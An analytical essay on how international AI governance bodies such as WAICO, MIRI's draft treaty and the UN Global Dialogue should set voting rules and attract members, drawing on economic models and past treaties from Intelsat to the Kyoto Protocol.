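The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the basic theory of voting thresholds in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined someone choosing a constitution before she knows which side she will be on in later votes. She faces two kinds of cost. External costs are the harm she can expect from decisions that others take against her interests. They fall as the threshold rises and reach zero under unanimity, because she can then block any decision. Decision costs are the time and effort of getting enough people to agree, and they rise with the threshold. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two, and Buchanan and Tullock saw no reason why that should usually be half the votes plus one.

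Decision costs rise most steeply as the voting threshold reaches unanimity. If a proposal needs 29 of 30 votes and one member demands a special favour for its vote, the other 29 can pass the proposal without that member. When all 30 votes are needed, every member can hold out for a reward. The table uses invented figures for a body of 30 states. In each cell, the first number is the expected harm from being outvoted and the second is the decision cost.

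| Votes needed | Routine decision | Intrusive decision | Urgent decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 30 + 2 = 32 | 10 + 6 = 16 |
| 20 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 18 + 3 = 21 | 6 + 9 = 15 |
| 25 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 9 + 5 = 14 | 3 + 15 = 18 |
| 29 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 3 + 9 = 12 | 1 + 27 = 28 |
| 30 | 0 + 20 = 20 | 0 + 20 = 20 | 0 + 60 = 60 |

An intrusive decision, such as opening data centres to inspectors, hurts an outvoted member three times as much as a routine decision does, so the best threshold rises from 25 votes to 29. For an urgent decision, such as a warning about a dangerous model, the burden of reaching a decision triples, so the best threshold falls from 25 votes to 20. A body that handles both kinds should therefore use a different threshold for each.

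External costs, as Buchanan and Tullock define them, leave out the harm of blocking a good proposal. The political scientist Douglas Rae counted both kinds of harm in a 1969 article. In a body of three members, each as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it, a member loses under majority rule only if the other two both disagree with it, which happens a quarter of the time. Under unanimity, a member never has to accept a proposal it opposes. But it favours the proposal half the time, and then there is a three-quarters chance that another member blocks it, so it loses three times in eight. Unanimity is safer only for a member that minds unwanted action much more than unwanted inaction.

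When a body that regulates AI fails to act, the result usually favours one side. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if a deadlocked body left a limit of 10^24 operations unchanged for two years, developers could stay under the limit while training a model that would have taken 9 × 10^24 operations at the start. A member that wanted looser rules could therefore get them by continuing to object to any change.

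### Consensus among 29 states and among 193

If each of n members independently accepts a proposal with probability p, the chance that it passes by consensus is p^n. If p is 0.98, the chance is 94% for three members, 56% for WAICO's original 29 and 2% for the 193 members of the UN. For a proposal to have an even chance of passing among 193 members, each would have to accept it with a probability of 99.6%.

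States don't decide independently, though. The European Union's 27 members usually take a common position, and many other countries coordinate in groups. If the UN's members formed 12 blocs that each decided as one, the chance that nobody objected would be 78%. Drafters also change a text to satisfy likely objectors before anyone votes, and a small state that dislikes a proposal may not want to be the only one blocking it. But bargaining makes consensus harder than the formula suggests, because a government that likes a proposal may still object to get something else, as India did with the WTO's customs agreement.

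For decades the General Assembly adopted most of its resolutions without a vote, which would have been nearly impossible if the 2% figure were a realistic forecast. A major drawback of consensus was that drafters weakened the texts until everyone could tolerate them. Even this kind of consensus has become harder to reach. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic issues, approved 13 texts in one batch, only one of them without a vote, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

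### When outvoted members will obey

Many international bodies decide by consensus even though it is so hard to reach. Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli offer an explanation in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2006). Buchanan and Tullock were writing about constitutions, under which a government can make the losing side obey. An international body usually can't, so an outvoted state complies only if membership is worth more to it than defying the decision.

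Suppose a body is worth 2 a year to each member under majority rule, 1.8 under a two-thirds rule and 1 under unanimity, which blocks some useful decisions. An outvoted member loses 6 by carrying out an unwelcome decision, but if it refuses, the body collapses and the member loses all future benefits. With the discount factor of 0.8 used earlier for linked agreements, those benefits are worth four times the yearly amount. The member would lose 8 by refusing under majority rule and 7.2 under the two-thirds rule, so it obeys under both. If governments care less about the future and the factor is 0.7, the benefits are worth only 2.33 times the yearly amount. The member would then lose 4.7 or 4.2 by refusing, which is less than 6, so it refuses.

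Raising the threshold from a half to two-thirds does not help here. Defeats become rarer, but a defeated member still loses 6 by complying, and it has less reason to comply because the body is now less useful. Unanimity works because no member ever has to carry out a decision it opposed. In Maggi and Morelli's basic model, states therefore choose either unanimity or the rule that would be best if everyone obeyed.

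The argument applies to decisions that the outvoted members must carry out. A body can appoint a scientist or publish a test result without help from members who object. States also have more reason to obey a body that can take away other benefits. If a state in the example also lost chip deliveries worth 2 by defying a decision, its total loss under majority rule would be 6.7, and it would obey again. A body that controls access to chips can therefore vote on more questions than one that only hosts discussions.

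### The climate convention's missing rule

The 1992 UN climate convention left its parties to agree on rules of procedure, but they never have. At their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, they couldn't settle the draft rule on voting, partly because Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters opposed majority decisions. Every conference since has applied the draft rules except the one on voting. Most substantive decisions have therefore needed consensus, and the parties have no agreed way to proceed when they can't reach it.

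In the UN climate talks, the chair has had to judge how much opposition is compatible with consensus. In Copenhagen in 2009, a handful of countries, including Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela, objected to an accord that the leaders of the main emitters had negotiated, and the conference took note of it instead of adopting it. A year later in Cancún, only Bolivia objected to a similar package. The chair, Mexico's foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, declared it adopted and said that consensus did not give one country a veto.

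In Doha in 2012 the chair likewise overrode Russia. At the next round of talks, in June 2013, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine refused to accept the agenda of one of the convention's permanent committees, and the committee lost its entire two-week session. Bolivia had protested in Cancún but could not cause comparable disruption. When consensus is left undefined, the objections of countries that can retaliate therefore in effect carry more weight, although no written rule says they should.

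Mexico and Papua New Guinea proposed in 2011 that a three-quarters majority should be able to decide as a last resort, but the parties have not adopted the idea. A vote would not have made oil exporters cut production, and deep conflicts of interest would have slowed climate policy under any rule. But the possibility of a vote changes the bargaining even when nobody calls one, because an objector who expects to lose has a reason to settle for a smaller concession. Founders of an AI body should agree on the fallback before the first real dispute, while they don't know whom it will favour.

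### Weighted votes at Intelsat

Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites, gave more votes to countries with a larger stake. Eleven countries founded it in 1964, and the American company Comsat began with 61% of the votes, which other members resented. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 tied each country's investment and voting share to its use of the satellites. It also capped each member of the Board of Governors at 40% of the votes, with any excess divided equally among the other governors.

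If the governors could not agree unanimously, an important proposal needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the weighted votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their weight. With 40% of the votes, the United States could block the first route alone, but it needed three allies to block the second. Its share of the votes fell as other countries sent more traffic by satellite, so the members did not have to renegotiate the treaty each time the balance changed.

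An AI body could weight votes by computing power. The United States has three-quarters of the leading capacity, so it could then pass a two-thirds vote alone. Intelsat's rules would prevent this. They capped each governor's share of the vote at 40% and divided any excess equally among the others. On a board of ten, the United States would have 40%, and China's share would rise from 15% to about 19%. Intelsat's board could adopt a decision with either the votes of at least four governors holding two-thirds of the vote, or the votes of all but three governors, whatever their share. The United States and China would need two more governors to adopt anything under the first rule. The other eight could adopt a decision against both of them under the second, which would require only seven governors.

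Those eight could then outvote the two states whose compliance matters most, the case that worried Maggi and Morelli. Weighting votes by computing power would also reward a country for buying more chips. A similar incentive suited Intelsat, where more traffic meant more revenue for everyone, but it would be strange in a body set up to limit large training runs.

### Separate majorities at the Seabed Authority

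The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Industrial countries refused to join under the original 1982 terms, partly because they feared that developing countries would outvote them. A 1994 agreement changed how the Authority's 36-member Council votes. One chamber of the Council consists of four large consumers of minerals, another of four of the biggest investors in seabed mining, and a third of four exporters of the minerals. The fourth consists of the Council's developing countries that represent special interests or regions.

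If consensus fails, most substantive decisions need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and a majority in any chamber can block them. Three of the four investors can therefore stop a decision that the other 33 members support, but no single country has a veto.

The 1994 agreement reverses the default for mining plans that the Authority's expert commission recommends. The Council approves such a plan unless two-thirds of its members, including a majority in every chamber, vote against it. Two of the four investors can therefore save a plan by not voting against it. The same chambers make it hard both to pass new rules and to stop a mine that the experts have accepted, so the default outcome when members disagree matters a great deal.

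Commodity agreements use a simpler version. Under the negotiating text for the 2010 cocoa agreement, published by the UN's trade and development conference (UNCTAD), a "special vote" needs two-thirds of the votes cast by exporting members and two-thirds of those cast by importing members. At least five exporters and a majority of the importers must be present.

Cocoa countries are easy to sort because each mainly sells or mainly buys cocoa. In AI, a chamber for developers of frontier models would have two obvious members, the United States and China. With so few members, the wording of the voting rule determines whether one country can block a decision alone. If a decision fails when a majority of the chamber opposes it, as in the Seabed Authority, both countries would have to object to block it. If a decision needs the approval of a majority of the chamber, each country would have a veto.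 France and other countries with smaller AI companies would also want to join, but admitting them would weaken the protection that attracted the first two.

The special protections have not brought every great power into the Seabed Authority. The United States has never joined, even though the 1994 agreement reserves it a Council seat among the consumer states. The Council had also not adopted rules for commercial mining by 2025. It usually decides by consensus, so the chambers can't be the only reason for the delay.

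### The veto and the Baruch Plan

Great powers usually want a veto, and a proposal to take it away can cause a dispute, as the Baruch Plan did. Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan in June 1946. He based it on an American report that had said little about punishment. Baruch added that violators should face swift penalties and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to use its veto to escape them.

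Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states first agree to ban and destroy atomic bombs, and that the veto stay. The United States could count on a comfortable majority in the UN at the time, so the Soviet Union had good reason to expect to lose votes on punishment. In December the Commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it never took effect.

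The veto was only one of the obstacles. The Soviet Union was building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors, while the Americans intended to keep their bombs until the controls worked. Dean Acheson, the American official whose committee had produced the earlier report, thought Baruch's addition about the veto was pointless, because punishing a great power would mean war under any voting rule. Abolishing the veto would have given the majority a legal right to act, but no means of making a superpower obey.

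Keeping the veto also has a serious drawback. When the International Atomic Energy Agency reports a violation to the Security Council, a permanent member can block action against itself or an ally. Smaller states then live under rules that the strongest states can suspend. They may accept this if the rules still protect them from one another, but it gives them a lasting grievance.

### Two vetoes in MIRI's draft

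MIRI's draft treaty is built on the premise that neither the United States nor China will submit to a majority. Article III makes the two countries the first members of an Executive Council, which sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints a Director-General. The Council acts only by consensus. The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, and heads the Coalition Technical Body, which does the daily work. It coordinates the tracking of chips, checks how their owners use them and proposes changes to technical definitions. Any Council member can veto the body's decisions.

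If waiting for the Council would pose a security risk, the technical body's Director-General can immediately change the compute thresholds, the number of chips that an owner may keep outside monitored sites, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. This is a sensible way to handle the urgent decisions in the cost table, because one official can decide quickly and the members risk an unwelcome decision for only a month.

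A veto in the draft can either stop training or let it continue, depending on the default. Training runs above 10^22 operations need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so disagreement stops the training. If monitoring later reveals worrying abilities, the technical body orders a pause, but any Council member can veto that order under Article III. Disagreement then lets the training continue, even though the danger is better known by that point. Protecting pause orders for 30 days, as the draft does for emergency changes, would remove this weakness.

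Challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites, raise the same problem. The Council must approve them by consensus, which on its face would let the United States or China block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it. No state had requested a challenge inspection under the convention by 2025, so that rule is untested. MIRI's draft also relies partly on both powers continuing to monitor each other with their own satellites and other intelligence.

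The Council can admit more members, but Scher and colleagues want to limit how many states must agree to a change. If each member independently has an 80% chance of accepting a contentious proposal, two members will both agree 64% of the time, five will all agree 33% of the time, and ten 11%. The draft lets the Council invite other countries to join debates and see sensitive information, but not to vote. This gives them some influence without slowing decisions, though it is unlikely to satisfy a country such as India or France for long.

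### How many votes WAICO needs

WAICO gives every member an equal vote. Once Dominica, a Caribbean country of about 70,000 people, ratifies the agreement, its vote in the Council will count as much as China's. Dominica signed on 30 July, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

According to Magliveras, Article 7 of the agreement requires two-thirds of all member states for a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting. The Council can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting only if consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted". The table shows the votes needed if everyone who attends votes for or against.

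| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras writes that any 13 of the 29 original signatories could carry a decision. The figure should be 14, because 13 votes out of a quorum of 20 is only 65%, short of the required two-thirds. Thirteen would be enough if at least one of the 20 abstained and the Council followed the UN's practice of not counting abstainers as voting. Even 14 is less than half of the 29 signatories. Of WAICO's present 38 founding members, 18 could bind the rest at a thinly attended meeting.

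Magliveras also worries, with some reason, about the organisation's first months. Under Article 15 the agreement enters into force after three ratifications, so the Council could open with three members and a quorum of two. He concludes that one member in favour would then be enough, but this is true only if the other member abstains. If both vote, both have to agree, because one vote out of two is only half. If all three members attend and vote, two can outvote any third member, including China.

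The early members will have unusual power because so many details are still undecided. The Council has to adopt financial regulations and a scale of contributions, and it will presumably write its own rules of procedure. China has already ratified, so two more states could join it in settling these before most of the other signatories have a vote. The Council would be wiser to postpone everything except provisional rules until, say, 20 states have ratified. That would be slower, but a state that finds the rules written against its interests may decide not to ratify.

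WAICO can fall back on a vote, which the climate convention cannot, and China has accepted that other members can formally outvote it. This is a smaller concession than it appears, because members can leave with a year's notice and a project that needs Chinese chips or money will make little progress without Chinese consent. If the Council tried to adopt binding safety rules for the strongest models by a two-thirds vote, China's response would be the first real test of Article 7.

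### Outvoting the United States

The UN has begun to take decisions on AI against the wishes of a leading AI state. No state had called for a vote on creating the scientific Panel, but in February 2026 the General Assembly had to vote on its members. It approved them by a large majority over strong American objections (Associated Press, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

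By November, even a general text on the Panel and the Global Dialogue had become divisive. Russia introduced a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development. The Second Committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. According to EconoTimes, the United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said it was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive talks had begun. Japan, Norway and Switzerland also opposed it. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly about procedure, so opposing the text did not necessarily mean opposing AI governance.

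UN committees do not count abstentions, so the text passed with 58% of the votes cast, though its 79 supporters are only 41% of the UN's members. Under WAICO's two-thirds rule, it would have needed 91 votes and failed by 12. Under consensus, any one of the 57 opponents could have stopped it. The British delegate pointed out that the vote proved there was no consensus, but this had no legal effect.

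The majority won because its proposal required very little of the outvoted states. Winning the vote could not give the majority the means to carry out its decision, either. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue. A limit on frontier AI training would require much more of the outvoted states. The same 79 states could vote for one, but the American government would still decide whether American companies had to obey it.

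## Who joins, how much they accept and where else they can go

A vote can bind only the states that have joined. A state that expects to lose on an important issue can stay out, leave, or take it to another institution. Stricter rules give more states a reason to stay out, so the founders of an AI body face a trade-off between how many states join and how much those states commit to.

### Why only three states sign

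The standard explanation of this trade-off comes from the economist Scott Barrett. Barrett (1994) looked for self-enforcing treaties, which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

A simple version of his model uses two numbers, which are invented here. Each state that acts, for example by cutting emissions or forgoing a dangerous training run, gives up 10, and its action gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 4. A state on its own does nothing, because it would give up 10 to get 4. The members of a treaty decide together, and they act only if they all end up better off than if none of them did.

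| Members | Each member's gain if all members act | A member's gain if it leaves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 − 10 = −2 | 0 | The members do not act |
| 3 | 12 − 10 = 2 | 0, because the other two stop | Nobody leaves |
| 4 | 16 − 10 = 6 | 12, because the other three continue | A member leaves |
| 10 | 40 − 10 = 30 | 36, because the other nine continue | A member leaves |

A member that leaves a large treaty saves 10 and loses only the 4 that its own action gave it, so it gains 6. Members therefore keep leaving until three remain. If one of those three left, the other two would stop acting, and it would lose its gain of 2. No outsider wants to become the fourth member, since it already gets 12 without acting and would get only 6 by joining.

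The treaty has three members whether there are 10 states or 100, because this calculation doesn't depend on the number of states. But it achieves a smaller share of the possible gain when there are more states. The three members produce a total gain of 90 out of a possible 300 (30%) with 10 states, and 1,170 out of a possible 39,000 (3%) with 100. Barrett's two models were more elaborate, but he concluded from both that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the problem.

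The stable number is three only because 10 divided by 4 is 2.5, which rounds up to three. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proved a conjecture by the economist Mancur Olson that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation. But he also found that "small" can mean fewer than three countries for some problems and even 200 for others. If each action gave every state 0.3 instead of 4, for example, the stable treaty would have 34 members. It would be that large because its members have little to gain from it, only 0.2 each.

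Economists have disputed how general the result is. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, pointed out that the consensus on small coalitions rested on particular formulas for costs and benefits. They showed that with other formulas a large coalition can form even when cooperation would bring large gains. A large treaty can also last if its members are patient and expect a single departure to end it. That expectation is hard to believe, though, because if one of 100 members left, the other 99 would probably keep a treaty they found useful.

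Environmental treaties have 25 members on average, and more than three-quarters have over five, according to lecture notes by the economist Bård Harstad (*Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*). How strongly this counts against the model depends on what the members gave up, because a treaty that asks nothing of its members can have any number of them. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly comply with treaties because most treaties ask for little that the states would not have done anyway.

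### What holds a larger group together

In the example, a state gains 6 by leaving, so any loss greater than 6 from leaving would change the result. If every outsider faced a penalty of 7, all the states would join once three were acting. The calculation assumes that members lose nothing by imposing penalties and that outsiders can't retaliate, an assumption Barrett and Dannenberg rejected for tariffs.

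In theory, a benefit worth 7 that only members receive has the same effect, and outsiders have less reason to retaliate because they lose nothing they already had. But members must be able to withhold the benefit from outsiders. They can withhold chips made in a member's factory, but they can hardly withhold knowledge about how to test a model, and they can't withhold an open model at all. Members must also be willing to withhold the benefit, and a chip maker loses sales whenever its government turns an outsider away.

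The number of members matters less when a few states cause most of the problem. Suppose that action by either of two of the 100 states gives everyone 8, while the state that acts still gives up 10. Neither acts alone. If both act, each gets 16 and gives up 10, and both keep to the deal because if one stops, the other will too. The remaining 98 states get 16 without acting. They free-ride like the outsiders in the first example, but here it does little harm because the two members can solve most of the problem themselves. Frontier AI training currently looks more like this example than climate change does, since the United States and China have most of the leading computing power.

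### Starting small, or asking less of some members

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) proposes that a few states that want strict rules start on their own and admit others later, beginning with those that want the strictest rules. This would soften the trade-off between broad membership and strictness.

Suppose five states want limits of strictness 10, 9, 6, 4 and 3, and setting or changing the limit takes four votes. If all five found the body together, the strictest limit that four of them want is 4. If the first two start alone with a limit of 9 and the others join later, the three newcomers may want to lower it but are one vote short. Starting small works only if the newcomers are better off inside with a limit of 9 than outside with none. The European Union expanded in roughly this way, from six states in the 1950s to 27 today, and it requires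 newcomers to adopt its existing law. But it could offer them a large market, which few other organisations can do, so its success doesn't show that the order of admission is enough by itself.

Downs and his colleagues also assume the states that most want strict rules can usefully start without the others. In AI, those states might not train any frontier models, so ten of them could agree on a very strict limit without affecting any training runs.

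Michael Gilligan, another political scientist, argued in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the trade-off comes from assuming that every member accepts the same obligation. Suppose three states are willing to cut their emissions by 30, 20 and 5 units. With a common target of 5, all three join and cut 15 units in total. With a common target of 20, the third state stays out, but the other two cut 40. If each state has its own target, all three can join and cut 55.

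The Montreal Protocol supports Gilligan's argument. Developing countries got ten more years to phase out the main chemicals and a fund to help pay for it, and the treaty now has both strict rules and practically every state as a member. But it also restricted trade with non-members, so the different obligations only partly explain this outcome.

Some AI duties are easier than others to vary between members. A country with large developers could test models before release, while one without any could report incidents and check who buys chips. A limit on training is harder to vary, because companies could move to whichever member had the loosest limit.

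### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set strict obligations for some states and none for developing countries. According to Harstad's notes, 35 countries committed to cutting emissions by an average of 5% from 1990 levels in the first period, from 2008 to 2012. Their targets ranged from an 8% cut for the European Union to a 10% increase for Iceland.

These differences helped bring in developing countries but put off the United States, although by Gilligan's reasoning they should have made it easier for everyone to join. In July 1997, months before the negotiators finished, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that would bind the United States without also binding developing countries in the same period. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. Gilligan's three states care only about their own targets, whereas the senators also cared about China's.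 A government may refuse an obligation it could easily meet if a country it sees as a rival doesn't have to accept it too.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each party write its own pledge. A party must submit one and report on it, but has no legal duty to achieve it. Nearly every state joined. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century even if every country fulfilled its pledge. The agreement's goal is to keep warming well below 2°C.

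A few countries with strict targets would not necessarily have done better. The first cuts are usually the cheapest, so suppose that in the earlier example a half measure gives every state 2 instead of 4 and costs the state that takes it 2.5 instead of 10. A state that drops out then gains only 0.5, so even mild embarrassment might keep it in. If all 10 states take the half measure, their total gain is 10 × (20 − 2.5) = 175. That is almost twice the 90 that three fully committed states produce, though still far short of the 300 if all 10 fully commit.

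Nobody knows whether the countries with Kyoto targets would have limited their emissions more or less under Paris-style pledges in 1997. Most countries that stayed bound by their Kyoto targets met them, but several in Eastern Europe did so easily because much of their heavy industry had collapsed after 1990. Emissions in countries without targets grew quickly.

The case for partial measures is also weaker for some AI risks than for climate change. A partial cut in emissions still prevents some warming, but if a single model could help start a pandemic, halving the number of such models would help much less, because the remaining ones could still do it.

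### How landmines left the weapons talks

Besides joining a body or staying out, a state can use another forum or create one. Cihon and colleagues distinguish four tactics: moving an issue to another venue, abandoning an organisation, creating a new one, and working in several at once to make them compete. They note that the United States has led most of the successful moves between forums, including moving intellectual property to the trade talks. Weaker states and campaigners can use these tactics too, as they did with the Ottawa Treaty on landmines.

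In May 1996, states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to restrict anti-personnel mines but not to ban them. Campaigners and a group of mostly middle-sized states wanted a ban. That October, at a conference in Ottawa, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, unexpectedly invited governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty banning the mines. States that opposed a ban had no veto over the new talks, so they could not block it. The United States took part in the final negotiations and asked for an exception for mines in Korea, but withdrew when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty, while Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out, as did the United States.

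The ban helped despite these absences because a country that clears its own minefields protects its people, whatever the great powers do. It also stigmatized mines, and open trade in them almost stopped, even among states that had not joined.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined and was using mines in Ukraine. They had accepted a strict rule that did not bind Russia only while they felt safe.

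Other moves between forums have weakened rules. In 1992 Iceland left the International Whaling Commission, which had banned commercial whaling, and joined Norway, Greenland and the Faroe Islands in a new organisation that was more permissive about hunting. Cihon and colleagues observe that a government can also move an issue to a weak forum to look active at home.

Some cases are hard to judge. In 2005 the United States and five other countries announced the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, which covered several large emitters without Kyoto targets, including China and India. Cihon and colleagues cite the view that it helped because it bypassed the deadlocked UN talks and secured commitments from these emitters. But the commitments were voluntary, and the United States and Australia could point to the partnership when critics asked why they had rejected Kyoto.

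Autonomous weapons are the AI issue most likely to end up in a separate treaty, as landmines did after talks in the same convention. The states that support binding rules could write one elsewhere, and it might discourage arms makers and stigmatize the weapons. It would protect its members less than the mine ban did, since a country that gives up autonomous weapons is no safer from those of its enemies. An imperfect treaty may still be better than none if the present talks fail again in two years, but if they are close to a text that the military powers would accept, leaving would waste that progress.

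### Clauses that make leaving less attractive

A founding text can limit harmful forum shopping but can't prevent it. For example, it can define the body's scope so that members must bring certain questions to it. WTO members must use the WTO's procedure for complaints that another member has broken WTO rules. Many regional trade agreements let the complaining state choose between that procedure and a regional one, but then hold it to its choice, so it can't try the other after losing.

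An AI body could similarly have the sole right to certify that a data centre meets an agreed training limit. States could still discuss safety elsewhere, but they could not use a certificate from a friendlier organisation to get chips. Giving the body sole authority over all AI issues would be a mistake, because it would also shut out any institution that did some of the work better.

Membership clauses can slow exit and encourage entry. The Paris Agreement barred withdrawal for the first three years and then required a year's notice, so Donald Trump's decision of June 2017 took effect only in November 2020. The delay let the next president rejoin within weeks of the exit. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids members to trade the most dangerous chemicals with non-members. Letting new members join on the same terms as the founders also helps, because a country that can join an existing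 body has less reason to build a rival.

Clauses on when a treaty enters into force can protect early members from having to act alone, but they also give holdouts power. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 states, including industrial countries that produced 55% of all industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia waited until the European Union had agreed to support its bid to join the WTO, then ratified in 2004. A similar clause requiring ratification by states with, say, 80% of the world's AI computing power would make sense for a training limit, but the treaty could then not take effect without the United States.

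These clauses do not bind a state that never joins, and a powerful member can withdraw after its notice period. They work best when membership brings benefits that members want to keep.

### What the Global Dialogue has produced

The UN's Global Dialogue has the widest participation of any AI forum and requires the least of participants. After months of consultations on several continents, governments and others met for two days in Geneva in July 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) examines the 18-page summary that the co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published on 8 September. The summary lists areas of broad convergence and remaining gaps, and protecting children from harm by AI was a recurring theme.

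The summary is the co-chairs' account of the discussion and doesn't commit any government. The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are expected to work towards common understandings on priority areas. The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, argues that including every country on formally equal terms gives the forum its legitimacy but makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

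Barrett's model suggests that high attendance at the Dialogue is little evidence of what governments would accept in a treaty, because taking part requires little more than travel and staff time. Governments that dislike the outcome can also turn to many other forums. The G7 and the OECD both work on AI rules, and Britain, South Korea, France and India have each hosted an AI summit.

The Dialogue could ask for a little more without losing many participants if it followed Gilligan and let states choose their obligations. Before May, each government could publish one or two commitments that suit its position, such as testing its companies' models, reporting incidents or protecting children who use chatbots. The scientific Panel could then report whether the commitments would together achieve much. Such commitments would have the same weakness as the Paris pledges, but two days are not enough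 to negotiate anything stricter.

### WAICO without the United States

WAICO had 29 founding members at its launch in July 2026 and 38 by November, about a fifth as many as the UN. China, one of the two leading AI countries, is a member, but the other, the United States, has shown no wish to join. Its absence may not matter much for spreading AI, since China can train officials in Ethiopia or Cameroon without American consent. It matters a great deal for limiting frontier training, because a WAICO limit would bind China's companies but not their main competitors. China would then give up 10 to gain 4, or perhaps less.

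China has made generous offers through WAICO and alongside it. According to Caixin Global, Xi Jinping promised at the launch 5,000 places in AI training over five years for developing countries, a weather warning system for 30 countries, and cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union, the Arab League and ASEAN. Xi did not reserve these benefits for members, so an African country could use the African Union's centre without joining WAICO. The offers may win China goodwill, but they give little reason for a hesitant country to join or for a member to stay.

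WAICO also overlaps with the UN. António Guterres, who attended the launch, said that more than 20 countries, including China, had joined a UN network for building AI skills, and that the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development. This kind of competition is mostly harmless, because a country whose officials are offered training by two organisations can choose the better course or take both. It would be more damaging if both organisations began certifying models as safe, because developers could take each model to the more lenient one.

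### A deal between the two leaders

MIRI's draft treaty starts with the two states that matter most, the United States and China, and brings in the rest with benefits reserved for members and penalties for states that refuse. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by these two to attract nearly all other states. The coalition could offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It could punish those that refuse with economic sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and it would disrupt work on superintelligence if necessary.

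This is a better answer to Barrett's problem than a universal treaty with no incentives, but no coalition of this kind has ever been formed, so the case for it relies on prediction. The draft would also require a great deal of its members. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a level that several 2025 models had already passed. It would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Many universities and small companies would be subject to inspection, including in countries with no vote on the rules.

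The two-state example also depended on outsiders staying unimportant. In AI, outsiders could catch up, so a bilateral deal would allow time to recruit them but could not replace their participation.

Each side must also be able to see whether the other has kept its word. In the example, each state keeps to the deal because the other would stop if it cheated, but a state can't respond to cheating it doesn't notice. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* therefore treats verification as the practical starting point (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026). Researchers from China and elsewhere wrote the paper for the Safe AI Forum, which promotes international cooperation on AI safety. It examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that another country can check. One such claim might be that a certain data centre ran no training above an agreed size. The paper also examines three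 approaches to checking these claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing, and they discuss how the two countries could develop them in a way that both trust. They do not propose a treaty or a limit. This is much less than MIRI wants, but the two governments could start developing the methods without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

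### Where the US–China talks stand

The US and Chinese governments themselves have agreed on even less. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they set up a regular dialogue on AI and promised a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council calls it the AI Dialogue, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported.

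Before the US and Chinese presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

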